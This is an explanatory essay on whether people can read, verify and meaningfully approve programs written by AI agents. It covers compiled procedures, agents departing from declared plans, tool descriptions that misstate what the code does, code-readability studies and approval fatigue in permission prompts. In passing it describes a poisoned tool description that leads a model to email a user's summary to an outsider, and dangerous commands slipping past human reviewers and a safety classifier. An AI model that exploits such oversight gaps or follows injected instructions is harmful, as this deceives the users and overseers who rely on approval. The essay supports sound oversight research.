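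Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Compile, Then Page*, translated procedures into pseudo-code without using language models. The benchmark they used already stored its procedures as machine-readable rules, and their conventional compiler translated the rules for all 830 tasks in about a tenth of a second. In the program for a credit-card application, for example, the agent must collect the customer's details, check that the username exists, refuse if it does not, and submit the application only after every check has succeeded.

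All 830 tasks compiled, so every program loads and every subroutine it calls exists, but this does not guarantee that a model will follow the programs. Yu and colleagues prove that the pseudo-code preserves the original rules, but the proof assumes that the interpreter, which is a language model, follows each instruction and reports the tools' results truthfully. Supporting software tracks the model's place in the program and shows it only the current part, about 570 characters instead of some 10,000, but does not block any action. If the model skips the username check and submits the application, the application goes through and the log records the omission.

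Yu and colleagues call this "soft" enforcement because the software manages the model's attention and not its permissions. They chose it because customers change their minds and supply evidence in different orders, so a rigid block might stop a legitimate action. They recommend hard limits in the tools for irreversible actions.

How well this works depends on the model. The table gives the share of 125 banking tasks that each model completed correctly.

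| Model | Original rules as prose | Whole compiled program | Compiled program, one part at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70.4% | 86.4% | 92.8% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 85.6% | 85.6% | 88.8% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 81.6% | 81.6% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 79.2% | 86.4% | 85.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.6% | 68.8% | 54.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.8% | 75.2% | 48.8% |

With the full system, DeepSeek-V4-Flash correctly refused all 86 requests the rules prohibited. All nine of its failures were on requests it should have carried out, which is safer than carrying out prohibited ones. The two weakest models did much worse with the guidance than with the whole program in view. They could work out their position in the program when the researchers asked, but did not keep to it unprompted. GPT-4o-mini often kept making checks after it had finished the job. Whether a person can trust a correct program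 therefore depends on which system runs it.

### What happened to declared plans

A plan that sits in a model's context constrains the model even less. In the experiment by Oota and colleagues, which used simulated household tasks, adherence fell quickly as plans got longer. The models preserved plans of four or five steps in 37% to 50% of runs, and plans of six or seven steps in only 5% to 21%. *From Plan to Action* (2026) analysed 21,120 runs of programming agents and likewise found that they often struggle to follow their plans, even though the plans affect whether they succeed.

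The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. Oota and colleagues used a rule-based checker that matched each declared step to the agent's actions, and compared its verdicts with those of two people on 100 household runs. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the checker scored 0.31 and 0.34 against the two people, who scored only 0.35 against each other. It seems hard for anyone to judge whether an agent followed a plan written in loose English, whereas the question has a definite answer when a conventional interpreter runs a program.

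Enforcement kept the steps in order but didn't ensure that the agent finished them. When software ran a complete plan without allowing changes, the agents finished every step in 54% to 73% of household tasks before reaching their action limit. A half-finished procedure can be worse than none, for instance if it moves files but never updates the records that point to them.

When agents could revise the rest of the plan after each step, they finished all of their steps. But a plan that can change is easier to finish, and its steps may no longer be the ones the user approved. Agent Functions and Playbooks have the same problem. The approval remains meaningful only if the system stops and shows the user the revised text.

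### What a tool call leaves out

Even a perfect interpreter only passes a request to a tool. Nous Research's *Code Execution (Programmatic Tool Calling)*, for example, describes how the Hermes agent writes a Python script that imports tools from a module of stubs, which are functions that just forward each call to another process. A reader who opened that module would find the code that forwards the calls but not the code that carries them out.

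Readers therefore rely on the tool's name and description, as the model does. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 19,200 tool descriptions with the code behind them and found that 9.93% did not match. This figure is an estimate because a language model made the comparisons. A small fraction of servers accounted for most of the mismatched tools. Most often, a tool did less than its description claimed, but some tools did more. In the paper's illustration, a tool described as only looking up the weather also saves the city in the user's search history, updates the user's profile and reports the query to an analytics service. Such mismatches may be deliberate, but they also arise when developers change the code without updating the description.

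Meijer's language partly solves this problem because a tool can itself be a readable program. The weather tool in *Virtual Machinations* has three visible steps: it finds the city's coordinates, requests the address of the forecast from the National Weather Service, and downloads the forecast. A user can read these steps, but beneath them are primitive tools written in conventional code, which most users could not read.

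Some tools are themselves language models, like `summarize_emails` in Michelle's program. Unlike an ordinary calculation, a model may give many different results for the same input. Xu and colleagues include this in their definition of a step, where Run_ω(Σ) is the set of results that a model might produce from the instruction ω when the stored data are Σ. The program may continue with any result in that set that passes the step's checks, so a person who approves the program accepts all of those results.

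Wrong data can lead to a bad outcome even when the program and its interpreter work correctly. Erik's program gets the bitcoin price from a web search. If the search returns a wrong figure, the program may tell him to buy shares he cannot afford, even though it runs exactly as written.

### The script as a witness

Faithfulness also matters after a run. The software engineer Rijnard van Tonder argues that a script is evidence of what an agent did, because anyone can run it again. Suppose an agent reports that 412 invoices are overdue. If it gives only the number, or adds an explanation written afterwards, a manager has to trust it or repeat the work. If it supplies the script that counted the invoices, the manager can check how the script defines "overdue" and run it on the same records to see whether the answer is still 412.

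The argument is strongest for calculations. Rerunning a script that sends emails would send them again, so an investigator still needs the trace for actions like that. Rerunning also requires the same data and the same versions of the tools. A different answer may only mean that the data has changed, for example because a customer has paid since the first run.

A more serious objection is that a script may mostly call opaque commands. An agent could write one line that runs a program called `cleanup`. The line would be readable, faithful to what runs and easy to rerun, but the reader would learn almost nothing from it about which files the program deletes. A script is informative only to the extent that its text contains the decisions the reader cares about, rather than leaving them to the commands it calls.

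### When "exactly" is true

As far as the sequence of tool calls is concerned, a reader can trust that the program on the screen is exactly the one that runs if four conditions hold. The display must show the program itself or a version that software derives from it by fixed rules. Conventional software must execute the program. The approval must cover only that version, so that any revision needs new approval. And the agent must have no other way to call its tools, such as a direct request after the program ends. All this assumes that whoever controls the application is honest, since they could show one text and run another.

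If a program has branches, the reader sees several possible sequences, and which one runs depends on the data. The reader can know an argument exactly if it appears in the text as a fixed value, such as an address typed in full. If the program computes the argument during the run, the reader knows only how it will be computed. The reader can know the effects exactly only if they also know what each tool does and nobody changes the tool between approval and execution. The reader can never know in advance exactly what a language model will write inside a step, although a check can narrow the range.

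Because `send_email` doesn't appear in her three lines, Michelle can conclude that the program won't call that tool. She can conclude that no mail will leave her account only if `fetch_mail` and `summarize_emails` can't send mail themselves, and the three lines don't show whether they can.

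## What makes a program readable, and to whom?

Suppose Michelle asks her agent to clear out her old receipts. The agent shows her the program below, which is exactly what will run.

```
for message in list_mail(folder="Receipts"):
    if message.age_in_days > 30:
        delete(message)
```

To follow the program, Michelle needs to know what each line does. Together, the lines go through the folder and delete every message more than 30 days old. To predict the program's effects, she also needs to know which messages are in the folder, and whether `delete` erases a message or moves it to a bin. To judge the program, she has to compare those effects with what she wanted. She only said "old", so the model chose 30 days, which is a bad choice if she needs the receipts for her tax return.

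A person can have one of these abilities without the others. A programmer who has never met Michelle could follow the program and, with access to her mailbox, predict which messages it would delete, but would not know about the tax return. Michelle may not be able to read Python, but she would object as soon as someone mentioned the 30 days.

Research on how people read programs mostly concerns whether they can follow a program and predict what it will do. *Early Career Developers' Perceptions of Code Understandability* (2023) lists the usual tests: asking questions about the code, having people fill in missing parts or modify it, and recording eye movements or other physical signals. Testing whether people can judge if a program does what they want is harder to set up, because it requires readers who already wanted something from the program.

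### Code that looks clear

Readable code can still be hard to understand, though programmers often treat "readable" and "understandable" as the same thing. *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability* (Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues, 2019) shows the difference with four lines of code from an Android app. The lines fetch the cookies stored for a web address, write them to a log and attach them to a request. They are short and use meaningful names, so developers and automatic scores would rate them as readable. But a developer who has never used the function `getCookie` can't tell whether it might fail, return nothing or change something else. The logging line is as easy to read as the others, but it may be a security fault, since cookies often keep a user logged in.

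Scalabrino and colleagues then tested whether any automatic score reflects how well people actually understand code. They took 50 blocks of Java code, each roughly 30 to 70 lines long, from ten open-source systems and gave each of 63 developers and students up to eight. Participants could look up the code a block relied on and search the web, then clicked a button to say whether they had understood the block. If they said they had, the code disappeared and they answered three questions, about the meaning of a name, the purpose of a call to another part of the system, and the purpose of an outside component.

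Scalabrino and colleagues compared the 444 evaluations with 121 measures, which covered the length of the code, how deeply its loops and conditions were nested, its names and comments, the documentation of the components it used, and the reader's experience. They found that no measure correlated significantly with either claimed or actual understanding. Statistical models that combined several measures did better, but not well enough to be useful.

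Readers' claims of understanding were unreliable. *From Absolute to Relative Code Comprehensibility Prediction* (De Silva, Kellogg and Chaparro, 2025) reanalysed 440 of these evaluations. Readers said they had understood in 304 cases, but answered all three questions correctly in only 77. In 89 cases they claimed to understand and then got at most one answer right. Taking longer did not guarantee understanding. Readers spent the most time, about six and a half minutes, on a block from a budgeting app, and two of them still wrongly believed they had understood it.

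The test was strict because some questions depended on background knowledge, such as what an abbreviation stood for, and a reader could get one wrong and still predict what the code would do. Even so, programmers clicking "I understood" was weak evidence that they understood the code, and clicking "Approve" is no stronger evidence of understanding.

### Which features help

Names, length and nesting still matter. Scalabrino and colleagues describe earlier research in which 28 developers understood software better when its names were meaningful and consistent. In another study, six graduate students carried out 44 maintenance tasks and needed less effort when the code was well organised and described itself. *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity* (2020) reviews similar studies, most of which found that existing scores fail to capture understanding. In one, however, nesting depth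 and the number of possible paths through the code did track how well students could trace it. A newer score, Cognitive Complexity, gives extra weight to nesting. According to *The Mind Is a Powerful Place* (2020), it predicts how long people take to read code and how they rate it, though neither measures whether they understand the code correctly.

This may be partly because a score measures only the text, while understanding also depends on what the reader already knows. Software can measure the length of the name `getCookie`, but not whether Michelle has seen it before. Scalabrino and colleagues point out that the same block may be easy for an Android developer and hard for a Java developer who has never written an app. Their 50 blocks were also all of medium size, because they left out trivial and very complex ones. Length might have mattered more if they had compared blocks of three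 lines with blocks of three hundred.

Readability is easier to predict by comparing two versions of a program than by scoring one. De Silva and colleagues tested ten kinds of prediction model, including GPT-5.4. The models often did no better than simple baselines, such as always giving the most common answer, when predicting how well people would understand a single piece of code. But they beat the baselines in 96.8% of set-ups when predicting which of two pieces people in general would find easier to understand. Predictions about a particular developer were less consistent.

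An agent could therefore write two versions of a program and use such a model to pick the clearer one to show the user, but this would not guarantee that Michelle will understand it.

### A language designed for reading

If understanding a program depends on knowing its operations, a designer can try to build a language from things people already know. Stephen Wolfram, whose company makes the mathematical software Mathematica, has worked on this for more than four decades. *What We've Built Is a Computational Language (and That's Very Important!)* (Wolfram, 2019) describes the Wolfram Language as a way for both computers and people to represent ideas. When his company connected it to ChatGPT in 2023, he found that people could also use it to check how a model had interpreted their requests.

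In *Computational Law, Symbolic Discourse and the AI Constitution*, Wolfram argues that no English wording is ever completely precise, because words get their meaning from how people use them. "Plus" can mean addition, an advantage or one of the wires on a battery. Lawyers try to compensate with longer and more careful sentences, and the result is legalese. Wolfram ran into the same problem when he wrote exercises for a textbook on his programming language. He could describe the early tasks in plain English, but the later descriptions became so involved that the code was easier to understand.

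Ordinary programming languages are precise, but they describe a task in the computer's terms, such as setting a variable or testing a condition. In an interview with Analytics India Magazine, Wolfram said that they were designed for humans to write and computers to read. The Wolfram Language has built-in representations of many things, such as countries, chemicals and images, so a program can be short and use the same concepts as the request. *ChatGPT Gets Its “Wolfram Superpowers”!* (Wolfram, 2023) argues that people can therefore realistically read the code that ChatGPT writes, which gives them a way to "know what we have". In a talk from the same year, *How to Think Computationally about AI, the Universe and Everything*, Wolfram recommends telling the model roughly what you want, letting it write the code, reading the code, and keeping it as a dependable component if it is right.

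In one of Wolfram's examples, about the colours of European flags, ChatGPT's first program failed. Wolfram ran it step by step, saw that it lacked a proper list of countries, and told the model, which fixed it. The new program produced an answer, but when Wolfram looked at the computation he realised that he might want to consider several main colours for each flag. Only he could decide whether the program answered the question he had meant to ask, and he was able to because he could see that choice in the computation.

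In another of Wolfram's examples, ChatGPT looked up beef production by country and then wrote a program to draw a map. It copied the figures into the program instead of including the query that produced them. Wolfram calls this "a slight pity", but it matters to anyone who has to check the map, because they could follow every line of the program and still not know where the numbers came from.

Wolfram was surprised to find that ChatGPT sometimes makes his language easier to read. Human programmers often put one operation inside another because they find it hard to invent good names for the intermediate results. ChatGPT readily names each result and spreads the steps out, which makes the code more like ordinary language. These names need checking, though, because a program runs the same way even if its names are misleading. If Michelle's agent stored all her receipts in a variable called `duplicates`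 and then deleted everything in it, the program would look like harmless tidying.

The main weakness in Wolfram's case is the evidence. He designed the language and has used it for decades, so we can infer little about other readers from his finding it readable. His company also has a commercial interest, because it advertises its *Foundation Tool*, which lets AI systems use the language, by promising "highly readable" input that customers can readily validate. Built-in knowledge doesn't remove the `getCookie` problem. A function that finds a flag's main colours shortens a program, but the reader has to know what the function counts as a main colour. Wolfram answers that the documentation defines every function, which helps readers who look it up.

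The language also covers some subjects better than others. When Wolfram wrote his essay on law, the language could represent a banana but had no meaningful way to represent "you", "should" or "eat", and office procedures are full of such words.

Even a perfectly clear program may be impossible to predict without running it. Wolfram calls this "computational irreducibility", and it can occur however simple the program's rules are. He expects it to create a dilemma for society, since AI systems restricted to predictable behaviour will be able to do less for people. Most everyday agent programs don't have this problem. Michelle can't predict what her receipts program will delete because she hasn't seen the list of messages.

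### One semester of Python

Most people who inspect an agent program will know far less than Wolfram about its language. Zi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*, studied 32 students at Northeastern University who had completed one introductory course that used Python. Each student worked on five small problems. For each one, they read a description of what a function should do and wrote down the results they expected for three inputs. Then they read a function a language model had written for the same problem and worked out what it would return for those inputs. Half the functions were faulty, and the researchers told the students that the code might contain bugs.

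In one problem, the function should spell each word in a list backwards and then sort the list. One of the faulty versions was:

```
words = [word[::-1] for word in words]
words.sort()
words = [word[::-1] for word in words]
return words
```

The notation `word[::-1]` reverses a word. Given "tar" and "pan", a correct function would return "nap" and "rat". This one reverses the words again after sorting them, so it returns "pan" and "tar". A student who follows the code will notice this, but one who assumes the function is correct will answer "nap" and "rat".

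Students got all three results right in 59.3% of 160 attempts when working from the description, but in only 32.5% when working from the code. Even when they understood the description, they failed on the code 58% of the time, and they did much worse when the code was faulty.

Unfamiliar notation was the most common complaint. Eighteen of the 32 students mentioned Python features they didn't know, such as the two colons in the example. Thirteen mentioned unfamiliar library functions, and seven had trouble with basic concepts, such as a function that calls itself. Zi and colleagues examined the code in these cases and judged it typically concise and idiomatic. Experienced Python programmers write this way and can read such code quickly, but it was hard for the beginners.

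The students also seemed to trust the code too much. Twenty-nine of them, at least once, gave the same answer for the code as for the description when the code did something else. Zi and colleagues suspect automation bias, a tendency to accept what a machine produces. Some students may instead have been unable to follow the code and guessed from the description. In either case, they were reporting what the program was supposed to do. Someone who inspects an agent program after typing the request could make the same mistake.

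A user can have enough reason to reject a program without being able to predict its exact results. Half the students (16) reported cases where they could tell that something was wrong but couldn't work out the output. Ten of them could identify where the code departed from the description, which would have been enough to reject it. The other six sensed a bug but couldn't connect it to the task.

Neither comments nor loops in the code made a measurable difference, but the sample was too small to rule out an effect. Four students complained that there were too few comments, and five that there were too many. The study was also done at a single university and used Code Llama, which was already old when the results appeared. Current models make fewer mistakes and can write in a simpler style on request, but the agent first needs information about which features its reader has learned.

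Replacing code with English descriptions may help some readers much more than others. Students who had grown up speaking only English predicted 88% of individual results correctly from the descriptions, while those who had grown up without English predicted 68%. The researchers found no such difference for the code.

### Plain English for people who know the business

In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) recruited ten people who worked in marketing, sales or business development and regularly used marketing data, but had no professional experience of programming or data science. A language model analysed 27 weeks of sales data from a hypothetical television company. The participants saw only its English explanation of the methods and results, not the code.

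The conditions were unusually favourable. Virk and Liu checked every explanation against the code and corrected any that weren't faithful to it. They made participants restate each method in their own words, so everyone had to read it. A highlighted note on every task warned that the AI often made mistakes. The three people who did best earned a $6 bonus on top of their $8 fee.

Even so, the participants did not consistently find any flaw, and all of them missed some that could have led to bad decisions. One task was to estimate how much sales would rise if the company chose the best price between $800 and $1,200, but the analysis tested only $1,000. Only five of the ten participants noticed, although doing so requires no statistics. Another analysis looked for the best level of advertising and other sales drivers, but searched only among levels the company had already tried. Nobody objected,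 although spending more than before is an obvious option for a marketing department.

Some participants could follow a method without being able to judge it. One explanation compared two ways of predicting sales and reported that the better one had a mean squared error (the average squared difference between predicted and actual sales) of about 133,936,095. It included a definition of the term and a note that lower is better, but nothing to show whether this error was low enough to rely on. The square root suggests a typical error of about 11,600, which could be small or large depending on normal sales. A marketing associate saw no obvious deficiencies and thought it was productive to compare two models. A chief marketing officer was less satisfied, saying "we're just supposed to trust the results."

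Omissions were especially hard to notice. When the AI had to suggest new factors that might predict sales, nobody named the ones it should have included. Most participants also missed that an analysis of sudden sales peaks had ignored the holidays, which matter a great deal in marketing. An omission, unlike a wrong statement, leaves nothing on the page to question, so readers need their own idea of what a good analysis contains. Michelle's task with the email program was much easier because she only had to check whether one particular tool was absent.

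Lack of technical knowledge doesn't fully explain these failures. Of the 79 flaws that participants identified, 72% involved technical content, so they could criticise statistics to some extent. About 41% required neither technical nor marketing knowledge. Virk and Liu conclude that people struggle to apply what they know in an unfamiliar technical context. For example, a marketing manager who always accounts for holidays when planning a campaign may still overlook them when reading about correlations.

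### Clearer steps and more choices

Virk and Liu next asked whether a better layout would help. They recruited 18 more people and divided each explanation into steps with headings. For half the tasks, they also listed two alternatives to each of the AI's decisions, with their advantages and drawbacks.

With clear steps alone, eight of nine people noticed that the analysis had tested only one price, compared with five of ten in the original survey. This is encouraging, but the numbers are small. If the layout made no difference, a gap at least this large in favour of clear steps would occur by chance about one time in eleven. The second survey also used newly generated answers, so the layout wasn't the only change. Dividing the text into steps made no substantial difference to how often people noticed the other flaws.

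When the researchers added the alternatives, only four of nine people noticed the pricing flaw. They suggest that the extra technical detail may have overwhelmed readers when the mistake was simple. On four of the eight tasks, however, people who saw the alternatives found the most flaws, even though the alternatives were unrelated to those flaws. Perhaps being offered a choice made them think harder. The samples are too small to be sure, but adding accurate information clearly does not always help a reader find a fault.

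Several participants wanted graphs and concrete results instead of descriptions of methods. An agent could similarly show a program's effects before running it. For Michelle's receipts, it could list the messages the program would delete. She might then see last month's hotel bill and object, even if the phrase "more than 30 days old" had not bothered her.

Virk and Liu acknowledge that people might find more errors at work, where they know the products and customers. But few people at work receive a warning with every answer and a bonus for finding mistakes. The researchers also set the tasks, so the study doesn't show how well people recognise when an answer departs from what they themselves asked for.

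### English that comes from the code

In Virk and Liu's study, a model wrote the explanations and the researchers corrected them by hand, which would be impractical for every program an agent writes. *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (Yuan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) mostly uses fixed rules instead. Its system translates Python into structured English, draws the user's attention to doubtful lines, and leaves some checking to software.

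The name refers to literate programming, which the computer scientist Donald Knuth introduced in 1984. Knuth wanted people to write programs primarily for other people to read. The programmer wrote explanations and code together, in whatever order made the ideas clearest. A tool called WEAVE turned the result into a readable document, and another called TANGLE extracted the code for the computer. Few programmers work this way today, but Jupyter notebooks continue the idea by combining text, code and results on one page. Universalis also resembles literate programming because it places formulas inside sentences. In traditional literate programming, the author writes the explanation separately from the code, so it can be wrong even when the code works. Yuan and colleagues reduce this risk by deriving the English from the code.

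Suppose a teacher asks for the average score in an exam that some students missed. The model writes a program whose main part is:

```
for score in scores:
    if score is not None:
        total = total + score
        count = count + 1
average = total / count
```

Software works out the grammatical structure of the Python and applies a translation rule to each part. In the style that Yuan and colleagues use, the result would be roughly:

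```
For each score in scores,
    if score is not missing,
        total = total + score
        count = count + 1
average = total / count
```

The rules leave arithmetic unchanged because most people can already read it. Some Python expressions, especially calls to library functions, are too varied for fixed rules. A language model writes a short phrase for each of these, such as "create a dataframe", while the rules still determine the inputs, outputs and surrounding conditions.

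The system then divides the request and the English text into small units, and a language model links each part of the request to the lines that carry it out. It looks for requested steps that no line performs, lines that nobody requested, details that the request left open, and linked lines that use the wrong operation or value. The line about missing scores matches nothing in the request, so the system highlights it and asks whether to leave absent students out of the average. If two students scored 80 and 60 and a third was absent, the average is 70 without the absent student and about 47 if the absence counts as zero. The teacher can answer without knowing Python. If she wants a change, a model revises the code and the system translates it again.

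After she has approved the text, automatic checks look for problems she could not be expected to find. The program might include the condition that `count` must be greater than zero, to avoid dividing by zero. A tool called a bounded model checker searches the program's possible runs, up to a set limit, for one that breaks the condition. Here it could find a class in which nobody sat the exam. The system would pass that example to the model, which would try to repair the code. A language model separately checks whether the program uses its library functions correctly.

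### What an English version can reveal

Before testing the whole system, Yuan and colleagues examined how many real bugs an English version of a program would reveal. They had DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 write programs for 148 difficult tasks, and collected 191 bugs from DeepSeek's programs and 203 from Claude's. Two experienced programmers then decided whether someone who didn't know the details of Python could recognise each bug from the English text. They judged that 156 of DeepSeek's bugs and 169 of Claude's were visible, a little over 80% in both cases. Most of the others involved library functions, whose names and arguments mean little to someone who hasn't used them.

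These figures count the bugs a reader could find in principle. An ordinary reader might find fewer, because the two programmers had the code, the tests and the error messages in front of them and already knew something was wrong and where to look. Still, for 86% to 90% of the visible bugs, a reader would need only the faulty line and a few lines around it.

Between 44% and 47% of the visible bugs arose because the request left something unspecified and the model made a plausible but wrong choice. Some programs removed records the user would have wanted to keep, and others substituted a default value where the user would have expected an error message. A programmer cannot tell that such a line is wrong without knowing what the user intended. For these bugs, a user who knows nothing about code but knows what they want may be a better judge than an expert, if someone points out the line.

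### Simulated users and real ones

Yuan and colleagues report that, across two models and two sets of tasks, the rate at which programs passed all their tests on a single attempt rose from 28.7–73.2% to 65.4–93.5%. In the experiments, a language model with access to the correct solution played the user in place of a person. It could answer only the questions that the system asked, so the results show that the system often asked about the right things, but not that people would know the answers.

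The researchers also ran a trial with eight people, four professional programmers and four with little programming experience. They used eight tasks on which the initial program had failed, and compared their system with three others that involve the user in different ways. Each participant used every system on two tasks, so each system had only 16 attempts.

The real users' success rate with the new system fell between the simulated results for DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.4. The trial used GPT-5.4, so people apparently did worse than the simulated user with the same model, though the comparison isn't exact because the trial used only tasks that had already gone wrong. Independent judges rated the quality of real and simulated answers to the same questions, and the simulated answers agreed with the human ones almost as well as the human ones agreed with each other. Participants rated the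 new system highest for finding problems, understanding the code and confidence in using it. But the Java experiment showed that people can feel they understand code when they don't. With only four people in each group, the trial is too small to establish how well the method works for non-programmers.

Much of the benefit seems to come from directing the reader's attention. Removing the links between the request and the English text lowered GPT-5.4's success rate with simulated users from 91.9% to 72.3% on the harder programming tasks. But a model chooses which lines to highlight, and in the finance tasks it sometimes lacked the specialist knowledge to recognise a problem, such as a trading strategy that relies on information from the future. A user who checks only the highlighted lines will probably miss such problems too.

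Yuan and colleagues did not separately measure how faithful the English is. They reason that fixed rules produce most of it, but a language model writes the phrases for library functions. In an agent program, the equivalent lines are the tool calls, where accurate translation matters most and this method relies most on a model's wording.

The system was built to find honest mistakes, but because it looks for lines that nobody requested, it might also help against attacks. In Meijer's example of a poisoned tool description, the model added a step that emailed Michelle's summary to an outsider. She hadn't asked for that step, so a system of this kind should highlight it and ask whether she intended it, though Yuan and colleagues did not test this use.

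The job can also be long even with highlighting. With GPT-5.4, the system asked about nine questions per ordinary programming task and 86 per finance task, on average. Between a third and a half of the questions led to no change in the code.

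## Do people read before they approve?

The researchers asked the students what Python functions would return and asked the marketing staff to find flaws in a sales analysis, so both groups had to read the text. A user can click "Approve" without reading. Those results therefore mostly measure how well people understand what they read, and we need separate evidence on whether they read before approving.

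Most of that evidence comes from coding agents and their permission prompts, so it applies only indirectly to agent programs.

### What Claude Code users approve

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, according to data that Anthropic published in August 2026. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93% and described "approval fatigue", in which people gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude shows them.

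Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without a prompt. Some of these rules allow any command, and many more allow any program in a language such as Python, which Anthropic considers practically equivalent to allowing any command. Someone with such a rule for Python has approved every Python program before the agent writes it. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts altogether.

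Most of the commands are probably safe and routine, as Anthropic acknowledges, so even a careful reader would approve nearly all of them. The 97% figure therefore doesn't prove that people fail to read. A test of whether they read would have to include commands they should refuse.

### A dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic studied this with 1,053 paid testers hired through a research company. They used Claude Code in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

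The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic gave the same commands to its classifier, a language model that decides whether to allow or block each action, and it blocked 937 of them (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, while the testers refused only 6 that the classifier had allowed. That leaves 110 commands, about one in ten, that both allowed.

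A tester might approve a dangerous command after reading it but missing the danger, so the 13.6% reflects both attention and ability. The drop mentioned earlier, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, is more informative. People don't forget what a command does during a session, so falling attention is the natural explanation. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

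The testers also had less to lose than ordinary users, because the files and projects weren't theirs. Some may have noticed the command and approved it anyway, reasonably assuming that nothing in a test environment mattered. Others may have been more careful than usual because they knew they were being evaluated. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it published the study to justify replacing manual approval with the classifier as the default. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) finds it entirely believable that constant requests for approval don't keep people safe, but points out that the classifier still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

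Even if these objections meant that the true figure for people working on their own projects was three times as high as 13.6%, those people would still approve most of the dangerous commands. But the result applies to one short command in a stream of similar ones, and doesn't show how often the same people would have read a program that set out a whole task.

Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. This is consistent with the study, because someone who knows a change could take down a company's website has a reason to read it that the tester facing a fifty-first routine prompt lacked.

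### People who expect a threat

A browser game is a useful comparison because its players knew that some of the commands were dangerous. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed about 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions. Players approved or denied an agent's commands under time pressure, and lost points for approving threats and for blocking safe commands. About 34% of the commands were threats.

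Wauters reports a mean accuracy of 66.3% and takes this to mean that the average player missed one threat in three. If the figure covers all decisions and not only the threats, it is about the same as the 66% a player would score by approving everything.

Players caught 88.3% of the obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes everything on the computer, while Anthropic's testers caught only 13.6% of "clearly dangerous" commands. The two groups saw different commands, and people who choose to play such a game probably know more than average about computers. But a gap this large suggests that many of the testers could have recognised the danger if they had been looking for it.

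Expecting threats also made players suspicious of harmless commands. They blocked `rm -rf dist/`, which deletes old files before a new build, 45% of the time. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands. Seven percent approved everything.

Players most often missed the command `npm run analyze`, which 64.7% of them approved. It runs a script stored in another file, though its name suggests a routine analysis. The game printed that script in the agent's log, just above the prompt, including a part that sent data to an outside address. Players missed the three threats of this type 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attempts to steal data or run hostile code. Some players may have read the script without understanding it, and all of them were in a hurry. Still, it seems that people tend to read the line they are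 approving and not the text around it. If a product displays an entire agent program but asks for approval of a single line, users may read only that line.

### One danger in a thousand

At work, dangerous commands are much rarer than in the game. Suppose that one action in 1,000 is dangerous and that a user gets 100 prompts a day. On average, the user will see a dangerous one every ten days. For the other 999 prompts, clicking "Approve" without reading has the same result as reading carefully and takes less time.

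Over a working year of 250 days, the user would see about 25 dangerous actions. If they caught 13.6% of them, as the testers did, they would stop three or four and approve the rest.

Careful reading would take a lot of time. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) timed people as they judged an agent's requests. The median decision took about 16 seconds when the prompt gave only a short description, and about 39 seconds when it also included the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps. At those speeds, a user who received 100 prompts a day would spend between 27 and 64 minutes on them. They would spend between four and a half and eleven hours reviewing prompts for each dangerous action they encountered, and might still fail to recognise it.

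The one-in-1,000 rate is only an illustration. If dangerous actions are rarer than that, there is less harm to prevent, but each one is harder to catch because the user has even less reason to expect it. Experience may not correct the habit either. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) said failures made them start checking an agent's work again, but a leaked password may cause no visible failure for months.

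Asking for more approvals could therefore make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats the reviewer's attention as limited and concludes that a system should restrict how often it asks, partly because an attacker could otherwise wear the reviewer down with many requests.

At a 97% approval rate, users reject about 30 prompts in every 1,000. If only one in 1,000 were dangerous, as in the example, nearly all of these rejections would have to be for some other reason, such as disagreeing with the agent's approach.

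### How developers ration their attention

Developers who use agents every day know that they can't read everything. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they keep track of their agents. Most prepared the work beforehand and checked the results afterwards, but rarely watched the agent while it ran. When they looked at its log or stated reasoning, they usually skimmed.

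Developers read more when more was at stake. One developer read and approved every line of serious software, because colleagues would rely on them to know exactly how it worked. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype. Developers also felt they had to reread the whole result after each correction, since an agent that fixed one problem might have changed something else.

To save time, they relied on four shortcuts when reviewing finished work:

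- They judged the work by the agent's plan, on the assumption that the agent had followed it.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code, the summary or the agent's explanation for anything that looked odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know well.

Reading the plan instead of the code is risky with an ordinary agent because, as Oota and colleagues found, models often depart from their declared plans. It would be more reasonable with an agent program, where software enforces the order of the steps. Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects is harder to defend, since developers are least likely to notice mistakes there. One of the developers released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that the lines "looked legit".

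The interviews took place in mid-2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers mostly gave their agents small tasks, which may be why they saw little need to watch. Larger surveys from 2026 suggest that this selective reading is common elsewhere.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that those who reviewed code carefully were not much more careful with permission prompts. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance. An action such as deleting data or reading a password file may leave no trace in the finished code, so even a thorough code review can miss it.

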